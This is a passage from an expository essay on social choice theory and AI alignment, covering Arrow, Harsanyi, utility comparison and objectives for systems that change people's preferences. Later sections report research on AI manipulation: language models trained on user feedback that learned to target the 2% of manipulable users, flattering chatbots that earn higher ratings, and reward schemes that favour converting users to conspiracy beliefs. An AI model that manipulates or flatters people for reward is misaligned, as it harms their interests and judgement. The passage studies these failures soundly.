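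What helps is comparison between people, and different kinds of comparison make different rules possible.

| What can be compared | Changes that lose no information | Rules this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing between people | Everyone may have a separate unit and zero | None that meets Arrow's conditions |
| Who is better off than whom | The same order-preserving stretch for everyone | Maximin |
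| Whose gain is larger | A new unit for everyone, separate zeros | Utilitarian |
| Both of these | A new unit and a new zero, the same for everyone | Maximin, utilitarian and mixtures of the two |
| Both, measured from a fixed zero | A new unit for everyone | All of these, Nash welfare and many others |

One shared threshold is enough to avoid Arrow's impossibility result. If a family goes hungry when its utility is below 3, A leaves one family hungry, C leaves two, and B leaves none. A rule that counts hungry families picks B without comparing people in any other way, though it ignores how hungry they are. Similarly, if "good" and "poor" mean the same thing to everybody, the group can rank options by their median grade and meet all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. Arrow accepted in a 2012 interview that his theorem did not cover this way of voting. But if people have very different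 thresholds for "good", the grades contain no more information than rankings, and a similar impossibility result applies.

Most specialists now read Arrow's theorem in Sen's way. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, call richer information the most promising escape from it. *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) goes further and calls the older reading of the theorem as a disturbing paradox "unnecessary and unnatural". The older reading also created a practical problem because, as the Nobel Prize's *Press release* on Sen's award noted, a theory that never compares people's welfare cannot deal with inequality. A ballot may have to ignore how strongly people feel, because voters would exaggerate. But for the charity this problem seems decisive, since a program that divides food among families can hardly ignore which of them is worse off.

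### How each assumption selects a rule

The three main rules give these results for the families, first with the original numbers and then with Dina's utilities doubled.

| | Option A | Option B | Option C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (sum) | 18 | 15 | 16 | A |
| Maximin (lowest) | 0 | 5 | 2 | B |
| Nash welfare (product) | 0 | 125 | 48 | B |
| Sum, Dina doubled | 27 | 20 | 28 | C |
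| Lowest, Dina doubled | 0 | 5 | 2 | B |
| Product, Dina doubled | 0 | 250 | 96 | B |

Rescaling one person's utilities changes the utilitarian choice, here from A to C, as it did when Ben's row was multiplied by ten. Maximin still chooses B, but only by luck. If Dina's numbers were divided by ten instead, the lowest utilities would be 0, 0.5 and 1.2, and maximin would choose C. Nash welfare chooses B whatever Dina's unit is, because rescaling her utilities multiplies all three products by the same factor.

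The option Nash welfare selects can depend on where each person's zero is set, though. Adding 3 to each of Farah's utilities makes the products 243, 200 and 120, and the choice changes to A. The rule comes from bargaining theory, where zero is what each person gets if the talks fail. A charity that uses the product therefore needs an equivalent zero point, such as how each family would manage with no delivery.

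d’Aspremont and Gevers (1976), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, asked which conditions single out each rule. They had in mind a planner who judges social welfare, as opposed to a committee that votes. Their result on the utilitarian rule starts from the assumption that the planner can compare people's gains and losses but not their levels. It adds unrestricted domain, social ordering, independence and two further conditions. One is anonymity, which means that swapping two people's utilities makes no difference. The other is the strong Pareto principle, by which the group prefers an option that is better for someone and worse for nobody, and is indifferent when everyone is. Only the utilitarian rule meets all of these. Kulkarni and Neth state the theorem with the weak Pareto principle, which leaves open how to rank options with equal sums.

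To see how the proof works, suppose a change gives Dina 3 more and Emil 3 less, and leaves Farah as she was. Each person's zero is arbitrary, so the planner may set the zeros so that Dina and Emil have 0 and 3 before the change and 3 and 0 after it. The two situations now differ only in who has which number, so by anonymity they are equally good. A gain of 3 to one person therefore offsets a loss of 3 to another, however well off either of them was. Repeating this step shows that any two options with the same sum are equally good, and by the Pareto principle, options with larger sums are better.

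The theorem is a weaker argument for the utilitarian rule than it may appear, because its starting assumption already rules out maximin. A planner who can't compare levels can't tell who is worst off. Yet levels are often easier to compare than gains. A planner may see that a starving family is worse off than a well-fed one without knowing how much more it would gain from a sack of rice. In 1978 Robert Deschamps and Gevers studied a planner who can compare both, and added two conditions: the person who is best off whichever option is chosen does not always get their way, and people who are indifferent between all the options do not affect the choice. Two kinds of rule remain. One is utilitarian, except perhaps in how it breaks ties. The other is leximin, which is maximin with ties broken by the second-worst-off person, then the third, and so on. The philosopher John Rawls defended leximin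 as a principle of justice, though he applied it to basic goods such as income and liberties instead of welfare.

Intermediate rules need a fixed zero, and the economist Kevin Roberts supplied the result that lets a computer use any of them. Given unrestricted domain, independence, weak Pareto and any of the assumptions about comparison in the earlier table, Roberts showed in 1980 that there is a function $W$ of people's utilities such that the group strictly prefers whichever option has the higher $W$. Everything else, including an AI system's own judgement, can only break ties. This is the step from a ranking to an objective, and Berdoz and Wattenhofer build their definition of alignment on it. They use a family of functions called power means. For $N$ people with positive utilities $u_1, \dots, u_N$,

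$$W_q = \left( \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i^{\,q} \right)^{1/q} .$$

When $q$ is 1, this is the plain average, which ranks options for a fixed group as the sum does. As $q$ approaches 0, it approaches the $N$th root of the product, which ranks them as Nash welfare does. As $q$ falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the lowest utility, which gives maximin. A smaller $q$ gives more weight to people who are badly off.

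For the three families, B wins when $q$ is below about 0.69, A wins between about 0.69 and 2.3, and C wins above that. Values over 1 reward inequality for its own sake, and few people would defend them. The families' preferences don't determine which value between minus infinity and 1 is right, so choosing $q$ is a moral judgement about how much Farah's empty plate matters compared with Dina's and Emil's full ones.

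A program also needs $W$ to do more than rank outcomes correctly. Suppose someone scores A, C and B at 10, 9 and 0. These scores rank single months in the same order as the utilitarian rule, under which the sums of utilities are 18, 16 and 15. But A followed by B has a higher sum than two months of C, 33 to 32, and a lower total score, 10 to 18. The same problem arises when the program chooses between a risky option and a safe one. Conditions that fix only the ranking of outcomes don't settle these choices. For example, Kulkarni and Neth prove that a reward meeting their version of the conditions must increase with the sum of utilities, but it can be any increasing function of that sum.

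### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi closed this gap in 1955 by using preferences among gambles. He also required each person's utilities to be such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Dina's 12, 9 and 5 then mean, among other things, that she is indifferent between A for certain and a gamble with a 4/7 chance of C and a 3/7 chance of B. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown that such utilities exist for anyone whose choices among gambles are consistent in certain ways, and that they are unique apart from the choice of unit and zero.

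Harsanyi's aggregation theorem makes three assumptions. Each person's preferences among gambles follow expected utility. The group's preferences follow it too, with everyone using the same probabilities. And the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is, a condition known as Pareto indifference. If all this holds, the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities plus a constant:

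$$W = a_1 u_1 + a_2 u_2 + \dots + a_N u_N + b .$$

To see why, we can write each gamble as a list of everyone's expected utilities. A coin toss between A and C, for example, is (10.5, 5.5, 1). If two gambles have the same list, everybody is indifferent between them, so by Pareto indifference the group is too. The group's utility therefore depends only on the list. If a coin toss decides between two gambles, the new list lies halfway between the two old ones, and because the group follows expected utility, its utility also lies halfway between. With any other odds, the list and the group's utility still lie the same fraction of the way between the old values. A function with this property is a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant.

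Harsanyi's theorem arrives at a weighted sum even though its assumptions don't mention adding or comparing people's utilities. But choosing the weights involves such comparisons, and the theorem doesn't fix the weights. Pareto indifference alone permits negative weights, though the strong Pareto principle guarantees that some set of positive weights will work. Giving everyone a weight of 1 leads to A, while raising Dina's weight to 2, which has the same effect as doubling her utilities, leads to C. A group using either set of weights satisfies Harsanyi's conditions.

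The theorem also covers only one preference profile at a time, which is why it doesn't conflict with Arrow's theorem. It doesn't require the charity to keep the same weights next year, when Emil may want something different. Nor does it apply to groups whose members disagree about the odds of future events.

Harsanyi's theorem implies that any rule other than a weighted sum of utilities must either sometimes go against a unanimous group or give the group preferences that don't follow expected utility. Suppose the charity can give Dina and Emil 4 each, or toss a coin to decide which of them gets 9 and which gets 1. Both expect 5 from the toss, so both prefer it. But the product of their utilities is 16 if they get 4 each and only 9 after the toss, whichever way it lands. A program that maximises expected Nash welfare will therefore choose 4 each. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's agent averages $W_q$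 over possible results, so with any $q$ other than 1 it can also go against a unanimous group. The charity could instead apply the product to people's expected utilities, which are 5 and 5 for the toss. That respects their wishes, but the group's preferences then no longer follow expected utility. Someone who cares about how equal things are after the toss may reasonably prefer to go against the unanimous group, since one of the two will end up with 1 and having expected 5 will probably not console them.

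### Do the numbers measure welfare?

Sen, and later the economist John Weymark, objected that Harsanyi's theorem is not about utilitarianism. Utilitarians add up how well people's lives go, but Harsanyi's utilities record which gambles people would accept, and the two can differ. Suppose each family's welfare is the square root of its utility in the table. Total welfare is then 6 under A, about 6.7 under B and about 6.3 under C. A utilitarian who knew people's welfare would choose B, while Harsanyi's sum with equal weights is still highest under A. Harsanyi's sum favours equality less than a sum of welfare would when people enjoy gambling with their welfare, as these families would, and more when people are cautious.

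Harsanyi replied that the risks people will take for something show how much it matters to them. A program could at least collect that evidence, whereas nobody has a separate way to measure welfare. But on this view, how much people want something depends on their attitude to risk. Two patients might want a transplant equally even though only one of them would accept a dangerous operation to get it. Weymark's point still holds in a limited form. The theorem shows that the objective must be a weighted sum of something, but it takes a further argument to show that what is being summed is welfare.

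In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond challenged a different assumption, that the group's own preferences follow expected utility. Suppose Dina and Emil need the same kidney and would benefit equally. The group is indifferent between giving it to Dina and giving it to Emil. Under expected utility, it must also be indifferent between either choice and a coin toss, because the average of two equal numbers is the same number. Yet most people think the coin toss is fairer than giving the kidney to Dina outright. An automated system that breaks ties by registration number would comply with expected utility, but it would give every tied kidney to whoever registered first.

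One reply is that a coin toss prevents favouritism and reassures the loser, and a complete description of the results would include those benefits. The philosopher John Broome went further and counted unfairness itself as part of the result. "Emil dies after an equal chance" is then a better outcome than "Emil dies without one", so preferring the toss is consistent with expected utility. This works, but the program's states must then record what chances people had as well as what they received. Redescribing outcomes also needs limits, because if designers may do it whenever expected utility gives an unwelcome answer, the assumption no longer rules anything out.

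The best-known objection to adding utilities is that one person with very large utilities can outweigh everyone else. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a utility monster, a being that gains far more from every resource than anyone else loses by giving it up. A utilitarian program would give the monster everything. If Dina's utilities were ten times as large, the sums would be 99 for A, 60 for B and 124 for C, and the charity would choose C, her best option, even though it leaves Emil and Farah with 2 each. Utilitarians reply that no such person exists. They argue that people's needs are roughly alike and that food does less and less good to someone who already has plenty, so in practice adding utilities tends to spread resources out.

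That is a fair answer about food, but a program works with reported or estimated numbers, and a wrongly set unit has the same effect as a real utility monster. Maximin avoids this problem, but it can impose large losses on others for a tiny gain to the worst-off. It would cut two families from 9 to 1.1 to raise a third from 1 to 1.1. A kidney program that used maximin might repeatedly give organs to patients whom a transplant can barely help.

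A popular fix puts everyone on the same scale, with 0 for a person's worst option and 1 for their best. This stops anyone with very large numbers from dominating the total, and doubling Dina's numbers no longer matters. For the three families, the totals are about 1.57 for A, 1.43 for B and 1.40 for C, so A wins. Now add a fourth option that gives everybody nothing. It extends Dina's and Emil's scales downwards, and the totals become 1.75 for A, 1.97 for B and 1.62 for C. The charity switches from A to B because of an option no one would choose. Sen's result made some failure of this kind unavoidable, because a method that uses only each person's own scale must break one of Arrow's conditions. This one breaks independence.

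Using the common scale also assumes, as a moral claim, that the distance from worst to best matters equally for everyone. That is hard to believe if Dina is choosing between two brands of rice and Farah between eating and not eating. The Stanford Encyclopedia's survey of social choice raises a related difficulty about expensive tastes. If one person is content with cheap food and another only with caviar, treating them as equally well off whenever each gets their favourite seems unfair to the first.

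Benefits to different people are easier to compare when the program measures something other than how well it satisfies their preferences. A kidney program can count the years of life that a transplant adds, and a charity can count missed meals. Anyone can check these counts, and ten extra years are more than two, whoever receives them. But these measures rely on someone else's definition of people's interests. A count of added years leaves out a patient's wish to be treated near home, even if the patient would gladly give up two of those years for it.

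## What happens when the system's choices change what people want?

A social welfare function takes people's preferences as they are at one moment. An automated system that decides every week also influences their later preferences. If the food charity sends lentils to families who have never cooked them, some will learn to like them. A program that plans ahead can account for such changes, but it can also exploit them, because some changes make people easier to please.

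### The social choice MDP

Parkes and Procaccia proposed the social choice MDP to model groups whose preferences respond to past decisions. In their main example, the advocacy group MoveOn, it works like this:

- The state is the preference profile, meaning every member's ranking of the possible causes.
- The action is the cause that MoveOn campaigns on next.
- After each campaign, each member's ranking may change, with probabilities that depend on the member's present ranking and on the chosen cause.
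- The program receives a reward, and the process repeats from the new profile.

If $s_i$ is member $i$'s ranking in profile $s$, the probability that choosing cause $a$ turns profile $s$ into profile $s'$ is

$$P(s' \mid s, a) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P_i(s'_i \mid s_i, a) .$$

Multiplying the members' separate probabilities assumes that, once MoveOn has chosen a cause, each member changes their mind independently of the others. This is a strong simplification for an online campaign, where opinions spread between friends.

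The number of states is enormous. With $m$ causes, each member can hold any of $m!$ rankings, so $n$ members have $(m!)^n$ possible profiles. Three causes allow six rankings, so three members have 216 possible profiles and a hundred members have about $6.5 \times 10^{77}$. For MoveOn's five million members, the number of profiles has about 3.9 million digits.

Parkes and Procaccia reduce this number by sorting members into types. Members of the same type react to campaigns with the same probabilities, so the program only has to track how many members of each type hold each ranking. Suppose a group has three members and two causes, x and y. Two members never change their minds, while the third, when they prefer y, has an even chance of switching to x each time the group campaigns on x. Swapping the first two members' rankings doesn't affect what happens next, so the eight possible profiles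 reduce to six cases. As long as the reward also doesn't depend on members' identities, a group with $k$ types has at most $(n+1)^{k \cdot m!}$ cases. For a fixed number of causes and types, this bound and the time a standard algorithm needs to find the best policy both grow as a power of $n$ instead of exponentially.

Computer scientists call such growth tractable, but there can still be far too many cases to compute. If MoveOn's members split evenly into two types and choose among three causes, there are about $7 \times 10^{59}$ cases. A program would have to approximate, for instance by rounding the share of each type that holds each ranking to the nearest tenth. That would leave about nine million cases, which a computer can handle, but the resulting policy might not be the best one.

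A policy, like a voting rule, selects one cause for each possible profile, so Parkes and Procaccia can apply the conditions of voting theory to policies. For example, a designer can forbid the program to choose a cause when every member prefers some other cause, and the algorithm will find the best of the remaining policies. The same method works for any condition that treats all members alike and that the designer can check one profile at a time.

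These conditions restrict each choice but not where the choices lead. Suppose the staff reward the program only for choosing their favourite, F, but every member prefers A to F, so the program is not allowed to choose F. If some members rank B first, it may choose B. If campaigning on B then persuades a few members to rank F first, the program may choose F too. It has obeyed the condition at every step while steering the members towards what the staff wanted.

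### The dispute over the Pareto principle

Kulkarni and Neth apply the conditions to the reward instead of the policy. Their reward $R(U, a)$ is the number the program receives for choosing $a$ when the profile of utilities is $U$. Because the rewards are numbers, they give a complete and transitive ranking of the options within any one profile. Kulkarni and Neth require this ranking to meet four further conditions from the theorem of d'Aspremont and Gevers: the weak Pareto principle, independence, anonymity, and invariance when each person's zero point shifts or everyone's unit changes by the same factor. A reward that meets these conditions must rank the options in each profile by their sums of utilities.

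The program still has to plan ahead. Kulkarni and Neth propose that it maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t f\left(\sum_{i} U_i^t(a_t)\right)\right] ,$$

where $a_t$ is the program's choice $t$ steps from now, $U_i^t$ is person $i$'s utility function at that time, $f$ is a strictly increasing function and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the odds. They call a policy that does this long-run quasi-utilitarian.

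Such a policy can choose an option that everybody likes less. Suppose three families each value option x at 2 and option y at 1. Choosing x leaves their preferences unchanged. Choosing y once changes their preferences permanently, so that each family then values its best option at 4. If the program adds up utilities with a discount factor of 0.9, the totals are as follows.

| Policy | First week | Each later week | Total |
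|---|---|---|---|
| Always x | 6 | 6 | 6/0.1 = 60 |
| y once, then the best option | 3 | 12 | 3 + 0.9 × 120 = 111 |

Parkes and Procaccia would rule out y. They argue that an organisation should never make a choice when all its members prefer another, and that MoveOn's members "would be outraged" if it did. Kulkarni and Neth reply that this principle may suit a series of votes but not the pursuit of long-run welfare, because an unpopular choice can lead to a much better future.

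This disagreement is partly about what the utilities describe. If 2 and 1 describe only the present week, families who knew the consequences and wanted the higher total would choose y themselves, since in the long run each would get 37 from y and 20 from x. Under a Pareto principle about whole futures, y would then be the better choice, and Kulkarni and Neth's policy would violate only the version about single weeks.

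The two sides really conflict when the families know what will happen and still prefer x. They may judge the future by their present tastes and not want to become people with different ones. The program would then override an informed, unanimous group for the sake of preferences that nobody holds yet. Parkes and Procaccia have the better case, because the total of 111 leaves out the families' reason for refusing.

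### Comparing utilities before and after a change

The total of 111 also assumes that a utility of 4 after the change means twice as much as a utility of 2 before it. Kulkarni and Neth's conditions don't support that assumption, and their proof contains a gap at this point. They show that the reward ranks options by their sums within each profile. They then write that the reward is "equivalently" quasi-utilitarian, which means that one function $f$ turns sums into rewards in every profile. This doesn't follow. Consider the reward

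$$R(U, a) = h(U) + \sum_{i} U_i(a) ,$$

where $h(U)$ depends on the profile but not on the option. Within a profile, $h$ adds the same amount to every option and leaves their ranking as it was. All four conditions concern only rankings within a profile, so this reward satisfies them whatever $h$ is.

But $h$ can change the best long-run policy. Suppose $h$ is 0 for the families' original preferences and −9 for their new ones. Each week in the new state then earns 3 instead of 12, so choosing y first is worth 3 + 0.9 × 30 = 30, and the program chooses x forever.

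Choosing a different $f$ cannot repair the theorem. Suppose the families originally value y at 2, the same as x. Every quasi-utilitarian policy then chooses y, because it is equally good now and better later. With $h$ as before, y is worth 33 and x is worth 60, so the program chooses x. The program satisfies all four conditions and maximises its long-run reward, but its policy isn't long-run quasi-utilitarian.

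The gap comes from the condition about zeros, which treats two profiles as the same if they differ only by a constant added to one person's utilities. Subtracting 3 from each family's utilities in the new state turns the 4s into 1s, which has the same effect as setting $h$ to −9. This doesn't change how options compare within the new state, because the gains from choosing one over another stay the same, but it determines how the new state compares with the old one.

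Kulkarni and Neth could close the gap by adding a condition that links profiles, for instance that a larger sum always brings a larger reward, even when the two sums come from different profiles. Adopting this condition means assuming that utilities keep their meaning when people change. That may be reasonable when a family learns to like lentils. It is much less obviously reasonable when people acquire a new religion or political outlook, and the choices they make under the old outlook or the new one won't supply a common scale.

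### Better circumstances or lower expectations

Even a common scale would not show why the numbers rose. For example, the three families could reach the new state in two ways. In one, the charity sends cheap tins for a week and spends the savings on a freezer. It can then deliver fresh meat instead of the old box, and each family values that at 4. In the other, the charity sends the tins with leaflets about how little other families get. The families become grateful and now value the old box at 4.

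The first charity improved the food, while the second only lowered expectations. But the state in a social choice MDP consists only of preferences. If the preference profiles are the same, the state is the same, and the program gives both plans a value of 111.

A later paper, *A Dynamic Rationalization of Distance Rationalizability* (Boutilier and Procaccia, 2012), shows how much a program can gain by changing people's tastes. In its social choice MDP, the reward is the number of voters whose favourite option has just won. After each win, voters who prefer something else may move the winner to the top of their rankings. In the simplest version, they all do so immediately. Suppose 60 of 100 voters prefer A and 40 prefer B. With a discount factor of 0.9, choosing A forever earns 60 in the first round and 900 from all later rounds, for a total of 960. Choosing B forever earns 40 and then 900,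 for a total of 940. The program follows the majority, but it would lose only about 2% by backing the minority, because everyone comes to agree with whatever it chooses.

Boutilier and Procaccia meant this model to explain why certain voting rules make sense, and it does that well. They proved that, for a large family of ways to measure closeness, the best policies are exactly the rules that pick the option closest to unanimous support. The same reward would be a dangerous goal for a real system, because the system would get as much reward for persuading dissenters as for giving them what they already wanted.

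People can also change without persuasion. In the original charity example, keeping the far pantry open was worth 140 and letting it shut was worth 123, assuming Ben's utility would stay at 1. Suppose instead that he gets used to managing without it and rates his life at 3. The weekly sum after the closure rises from 12 to 14, and the total becomes 15 + 0.9 × 140 = 141. The program now closes the pantry because it predicts that Ben will partly adapt.

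Philosophers call preferences like Ben's adaptive. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster named the process after the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster distinguished this from deliberately changing one's character, for example by working at wanting less money. The fox's preference changes without his noticing, in response to what he can get. Elster thought this undermined the idea that a just society is one that satisfies people's wants, because those wants may result from a lack of options. He also discussed the reverse case, in which industrialisation gives people more but makes their wants grow even faster. A program that relied only on later satisfaction would count that as a loss.

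Amartya Sen observed that people can come to accept deprivation, so he proposed assessing what they are able to do and be, such as whether they can eat well, move about freely and take part in public life. These measures would reflect the closure of Ben's pantry however well he adapted to it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites feminist and critical race scholarship that similarly argues that unequal power can shape people's preferences about work, care and obedience.

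Not every adapted preference should be discounted, though. Someone who loses their sight and comes to love radio drama isn't deceiving themselves. In a 2009 paper, the philosopher Donald Bruckner argued that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing, and that the test should be whether people endorse them on reflection. A friend can sensibly apply this test in conversation, but a program that uses it on thousands of people has to predict what each would endorse, and a mistaken prediction could lead it to override someone who is content.

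### Which preferences should judge the change?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a more general model, the dynamic reward MDP. Each state has two separate parts, the condition of the world and the person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and moods. The model can use any cognitive state to evaluate any step, even if the person was in a different cognitive state at that step.

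Judging by the families' original preferences separates the two charities. The fresh meat is then worth 4 to each family, so buying the freezer still scores 111. The old box is worth only 2, so the plan with the leaflets scores 3 + 0.9 × 60 = 57, less than the 60 for always choosing x. But original preferences are not always the right standard. A programme that teaches adults to read might seem pointless to some of them beforehand and invaluable afterwards.

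Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that differ in which preferences they trust.

| Objective | Whose preferences judge the outcome | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment, for that moment | It pays the system to change people so that later moments score higher |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, for the whole period | It ignores every earlier objection to being changed |
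| Initial reward | The person's at the start, for the whole period | It can prevent people from changing their minds, or make their later selves miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | It gives up on helping people develop beyond that, and can still push them into unwanted changes |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | Doing nothing is often the only policy left |
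| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | It permits tricks that work immediately, and the system plans poorly |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose the set, and pursuing it can still change people for the worse |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have, each of which must rate the policy at least as highly as inaction | Inaction may be the only policy that passes |

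In the main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. At first, Bob values each step without one at 10 and seeing one at −100. Seeing one turns him into a believer, who values seeing each further one at 100 and each step without one at −100. Over three steps, leaving Bob alone gives a total real-time reward of 30, while converting him gives −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the system converts him. Under the final reward objective, it would convert him even if there were only one step, because the converted Bob approves of his conversion.

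Under initial reward, the system protects Bob if he starts as a sceptic. If he starts as a believer, the system should keep him one, and convert him again if he loses interest. Initial reward can also lead the system to change people in ways that make them unhappy. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life. Judged by his original ambition, the best policy is to encourage Derek to become a poet and keep him at it.

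The social choice MDP fits into this table. Carroll and colleagues point out that real-time reward is the most natural reading when preferences are part of the state and the reward at each step depends on them. Kulkarni and Neth's criterion is a group version of this reward. Carroll and colleagues also prove that, under fairly weak conditions, real-time reward always favours influence over a long enough period. Their simplest setting has two possible sets of preferences and one irreversible way to move between them. If the average reward after the change is higher than any the system could get without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will make the change. The three families' move from 6 to 12 a week meets this condition.

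Planning over shorter periods keeps a system from benefiting from slow manipulation, but it does not solve the problem because the system also ignores delayed harms. For example, clickbait attracts clicks immediately but later erodes readers' trust, which is one reason YouTube explored longer planning horizons for its recommendations.

No formula that uses only the numbers representing people's preferences can tell good influence from bad. Carroll and colleagues show this with the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch when an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the nudge beforehand, but once she has more energy she wants the trainer to keep nudging her, even when she is tired. Her numbers are the same as Bob's. Most people would probably trust Diana's judgment after she gains energy and Bob's before he adopted his false beliefs, so a formula that gives the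 right answer for one must give the wrong answer for the other. A fuller description could include Bob's false beliefs, but somebody would then have to decide which beliefs are false and which features of a person's change matter.

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues devised, avoids these judgements by allowing only policies that every possible version of a person would accept. It treats a person's different selves much as the Pareto principle treats different people. Kanwal and Tran object that doing nothing always passes the test, so a real system that followed it would often do nothing. The difficulty is greater for groups because every possible self of every member has a veto, so a policy that affects a million people is very unlikely to pass. It is also unclear what inaction would mean. If the charity's program does nothing, both pantries go without food, and if the kidney program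 does nothing, the organ spoils.

### One person as a group of selves

Instead of giving each self a veto, we could weigh the selves against one another. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) applies social choice theory to a single person whose values change. The book grew out of Pettigrew's decision about whether to adopt a child. Adopting might change how much time with friends mattered to Pettigrew compared with time with the child. Pettigrew treats a person's past, present and future selves as members of a group, and makes the person's utility function a weighted sum of the selves' utility functions.

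One of the book's examples is Fernando, whose pension scheme offers him an irrevocable option to give 10% of his payments to charity after he retires. Fernando likes the idea now but knows he will want his children to have the money once he retires. Suppose his present self values the gift to charity at 8 and the gift to his children at 5, while his retired self values them at 4 and 9. If the present self has weight $w$ and the retired self has weight $1 - w$, charity scores $4 + 4w$ and the children score $9 - 4w$. Fernando should sign up if $w$ is above 5/8.

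So the choice depends on the weights, and rationality alone does not fix them. Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to selves that resemble the present one, and some to past selves whose sacrifices the person now benefits from. Burri (2022), in her *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that this gives limited guidance. Her example is Fernanda, who now wants to spend money on quirky portraits but will later prefer to give it to charity. If Fernanda gives more weight to selves like her present one, she should buy the portraits, though her later values seem morally better. Pettigrew's method could give extra weight to better values, but the choice would then depend mostly on a moral judgement from outside the method.

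The weighted sum also requires utilities to be comparable between selves, and Pettigrew devotes a chapter to whether they can be. Kulkarni and Neth's proof does not include this assumption. A person may be able to make such comparisons roughly, from memory or by watching friends become parents. A system that serves a large group would need to make them for everyone, including selves that will exist only if the system makes a particular choice.

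The two cases also differ morally. Fernando may bind his later self because it is his own life, but a program that sets the weights for the charity's families decides how much their present wishes count against those of the people it could turn them into. If it can also choose weights that favour the easily satisfied selves, the weighted sum does not protect the families from manipulation. Someone who does not benefit from the change needs to set the weights before the program starts.

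### Evidence of influence, and proposals to limit it

Experiments already show that AI systems can change people in ways that earn the systems good ratings. In experiments with 1,604 participants, reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues had people talk to chatbots about personal conflicts. Those who talked to a flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again. A system that learned from these ratings would become more flattering, even though the other people in the conflicts had no say in the ratings.

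Averages can hide this kind of influence, because a system can target only the few people whose approval is easiest to win. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. Because the users were simulated, the experiment does not show how often this happens in practice.

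Keeping preferences as they were isn't a good answer either. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that systems tied closely to people's past preferences will gradually stop matching what people want as culture, generations and conditions change. A benefits program trained on priorities from 1950 would still treat married women as if they did not want careers, which would help keep them at home.

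Kanwal and Tran argue that designers should limit a system's influence on what people want, since they can't avoid it. They point out that schools and public health campaigns change preferences deliberately, often with good reason. They propose that a system try to improve people's well-being using only policies that stay within certain limits. One limit restricts conflict between a person's layers of preference, from momentary wants to lasting values. Another restricts how much the person, looking back at the end, would regret what happened. The proposal also calls for limits on manipulating people and distorting their beliefs.

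The regret limit has the same weakness as final reward, because Bob has no regrets once his preferences have fully changed. It can protect people only when combined with the limit on manipulation, which requires someone to decide what influence counts as manipulation. Kanwal and Tran present their mathematics as a sketch, and its tolerance levels are placeholders that a designer or regulator would have to replace.

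Their limits also apply to one person's life. A group needs a further rule for decisions that change some people acceptably and others too much. If changing one family too much is enough to block a policy, the charity may be unable to send lentils to anyone. If the limit applies only to the average, the program can satisfy it while manipulating 2% of the families.

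## What if people value the future differently or hold different beliefs?

The food charity's program discounted everyone's future at the same rate, 0.9 a week, and used one set of probabilities for everybody. Real families differ in how patient they are and in what they expect to happen, even if their wants never change. Either difference can make the method of adding up utilities with fixed weights fail.

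### The agent that never starts work

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) describes an agent that has two objectives, work and play, and pursues one of them each day. A day of play gives a reward of 0.5, and a day of work gives 0.3. The discount factor is 0.5 for play, because a day off next week has little appeal now, and 0.9 for work, because the benefits of work come later anyway. The objectives could also belong to two people who share a household robot.

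To value a plan, the agent discounts each objective at its own rate and adds the results.

| Plan | From play | From work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play for one day, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on, so the agent plays. The next day it faces the same choice, and the same plan is best again. The agent therefore always plays, which it ranks lowest of the four.

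Today, the agent values playing tomorrow at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and working tomorrow at 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so it intends to work. When tomorrow comes, playing is worth 0.5 and working is worth 0.3, so it prefers to play. The agent reverses itself because it adds together two objectives that are discounted at different rates. Neither objective has changed, and an agent with only one of them would never reverse itself.

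### Pitis's impossibility theorem

Pitis proved that this problem is general. Suppose that each member's preferences follow expected utility and meet the first condition below, and that there are at least three policies, none of them a random mixture of the other two. Then no group preference can meet the two conditions that Harsanyi's theorem puts on the group, expected utility and Pareto indifference, together with these three:

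- Dynamic consistency: the group ranks tomorrow's plans today in the same order as it will rank them tomorrow.
- Unrestricted domain: as in Arrow's theorem, the group has a preference whatever its members prefer, here even if some are more patient than others.
- Sensitivity: each member's preferences can make a difference to the group's.

By Harsanyi's theorem, the group's value for a plan is a weighted sum of the members' values. Take two members with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and discount factors $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$, and compare two plans that begin with the same action today and differ only from tomorrow. Let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be how much better the first plan is for each member, as measured tomorrow. There are two ways to calculate how much better it is for the group today. One discounts each member's difference and then adds. The other adds first and then discounts the sum by a factor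 $\gamma$ for the whole group, which dynamic consistency guarantees to exist. The results must match:

$$w_1 \gamma_1 D_1 + w_2 \gamma_2 D_2 = \gamma \, (w_1 D_1 + w_2 D_2) .$$

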